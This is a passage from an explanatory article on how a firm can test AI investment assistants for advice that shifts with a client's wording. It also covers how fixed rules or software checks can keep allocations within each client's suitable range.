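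The average alone can mislead. Suppose a firm tests two assistants on 1,000 clients, again with invented figures. The first gives 940 clients identical advice both times but moves the other 60, who all have short deadlines, from 10 to 60 per cent in shares, so its average change is only 3 points. The second moves everyone by 8 points, but it usually recommends something near the middle of a wide range, and only five clients end up outside it. The first assistant does far more damage despite its smaller average change.

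A small sample can also miss rare failures. If none of 300 randomly chosen pairs pushes a client outside her range, the true rate could still be about 1 per cent, or 500 people at a firm with 50,000 clients. Larger samples cost little, since the audit by Bakshi and colleagues made 47,264 requests for about $98 in fees. Setting the suitable ranges would cost the firm much more because it takes an adviser's time.

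Not everyone in the failing group would receive bad advice, because each client uses only one wording. To estimate how many would, the firm needs to check its records for how often clients use the phrase that leads to bad advice. It should also run the opposite test, with the same phrasing and different facts. An assistant that recommended 50 per cent in shares to everybody would pass the paired test but fail when the firm compared Maya's two versions.

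### Who sets the allocation

The firm can also prevent most wording effects by having the model only gather facts, rather than choose the portfolio from the conversation. The model fills in fields for the goal, date, amount and risk tolerance, Maya confirms them, and a fixed rule calculates the portfolio.

An invented rule puts 10 per cent in shares for any goal due within five years, and 50, 70 or 85 per cent for later goals if the client's risk tolerance is low, moderate or high, respectively. Maya gets 10 per cent in version A and 70 per cent in version B. "In 30 years", "in 2056" and "when I turn 64" all lead to 70 per cent, provided the model records the right date. The firm can also give an examiner ESMA's decision rules on one page, and state in a suitability report exactly which facts produced the result.

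Wording can still affect what the model writes in the fields. If Maya asks about the chance of losing money, the model might record her tolerance as low, and the rule would then give her 50 per cent. But the mistake would now appear as an entry she can see and correct, instead of being hidden in the portfolio. Bakshi and colleagues similarly recommend that any firm wanting to discount unreliable answers to risk questions do so in software, where someone can check the calculation, rather than through an instruction to the model.

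A fixed rule also has faults. This one treats a goal due in four years and eleven months completely differently from one due in five years and one month, and the firm would need to smooth out that jump. The rule also ignores any information it has no field for, such as Maya's ability to put off her house purchase for two years, which a model that sets the allocation might use sensibly. And a bad rule affects every client, as Schwab's cash allocations did.

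A firm that wants some of the model's flexibility can let the model propose a portfolio and use fixed software to reject anything outside the client's suitable range. The software would block the 40 per cent recommendation in version A, but in version B Maya could still get 60 or 80 per cent depending on her phrasing. Some large firms are cautious about giving models more control than this. Saurack reports that Morgan Stanley planned in 2026 to test assistants that analyse investments and suggest strategies to clients at any hour, but would not let them make portfolio decisions on their own.
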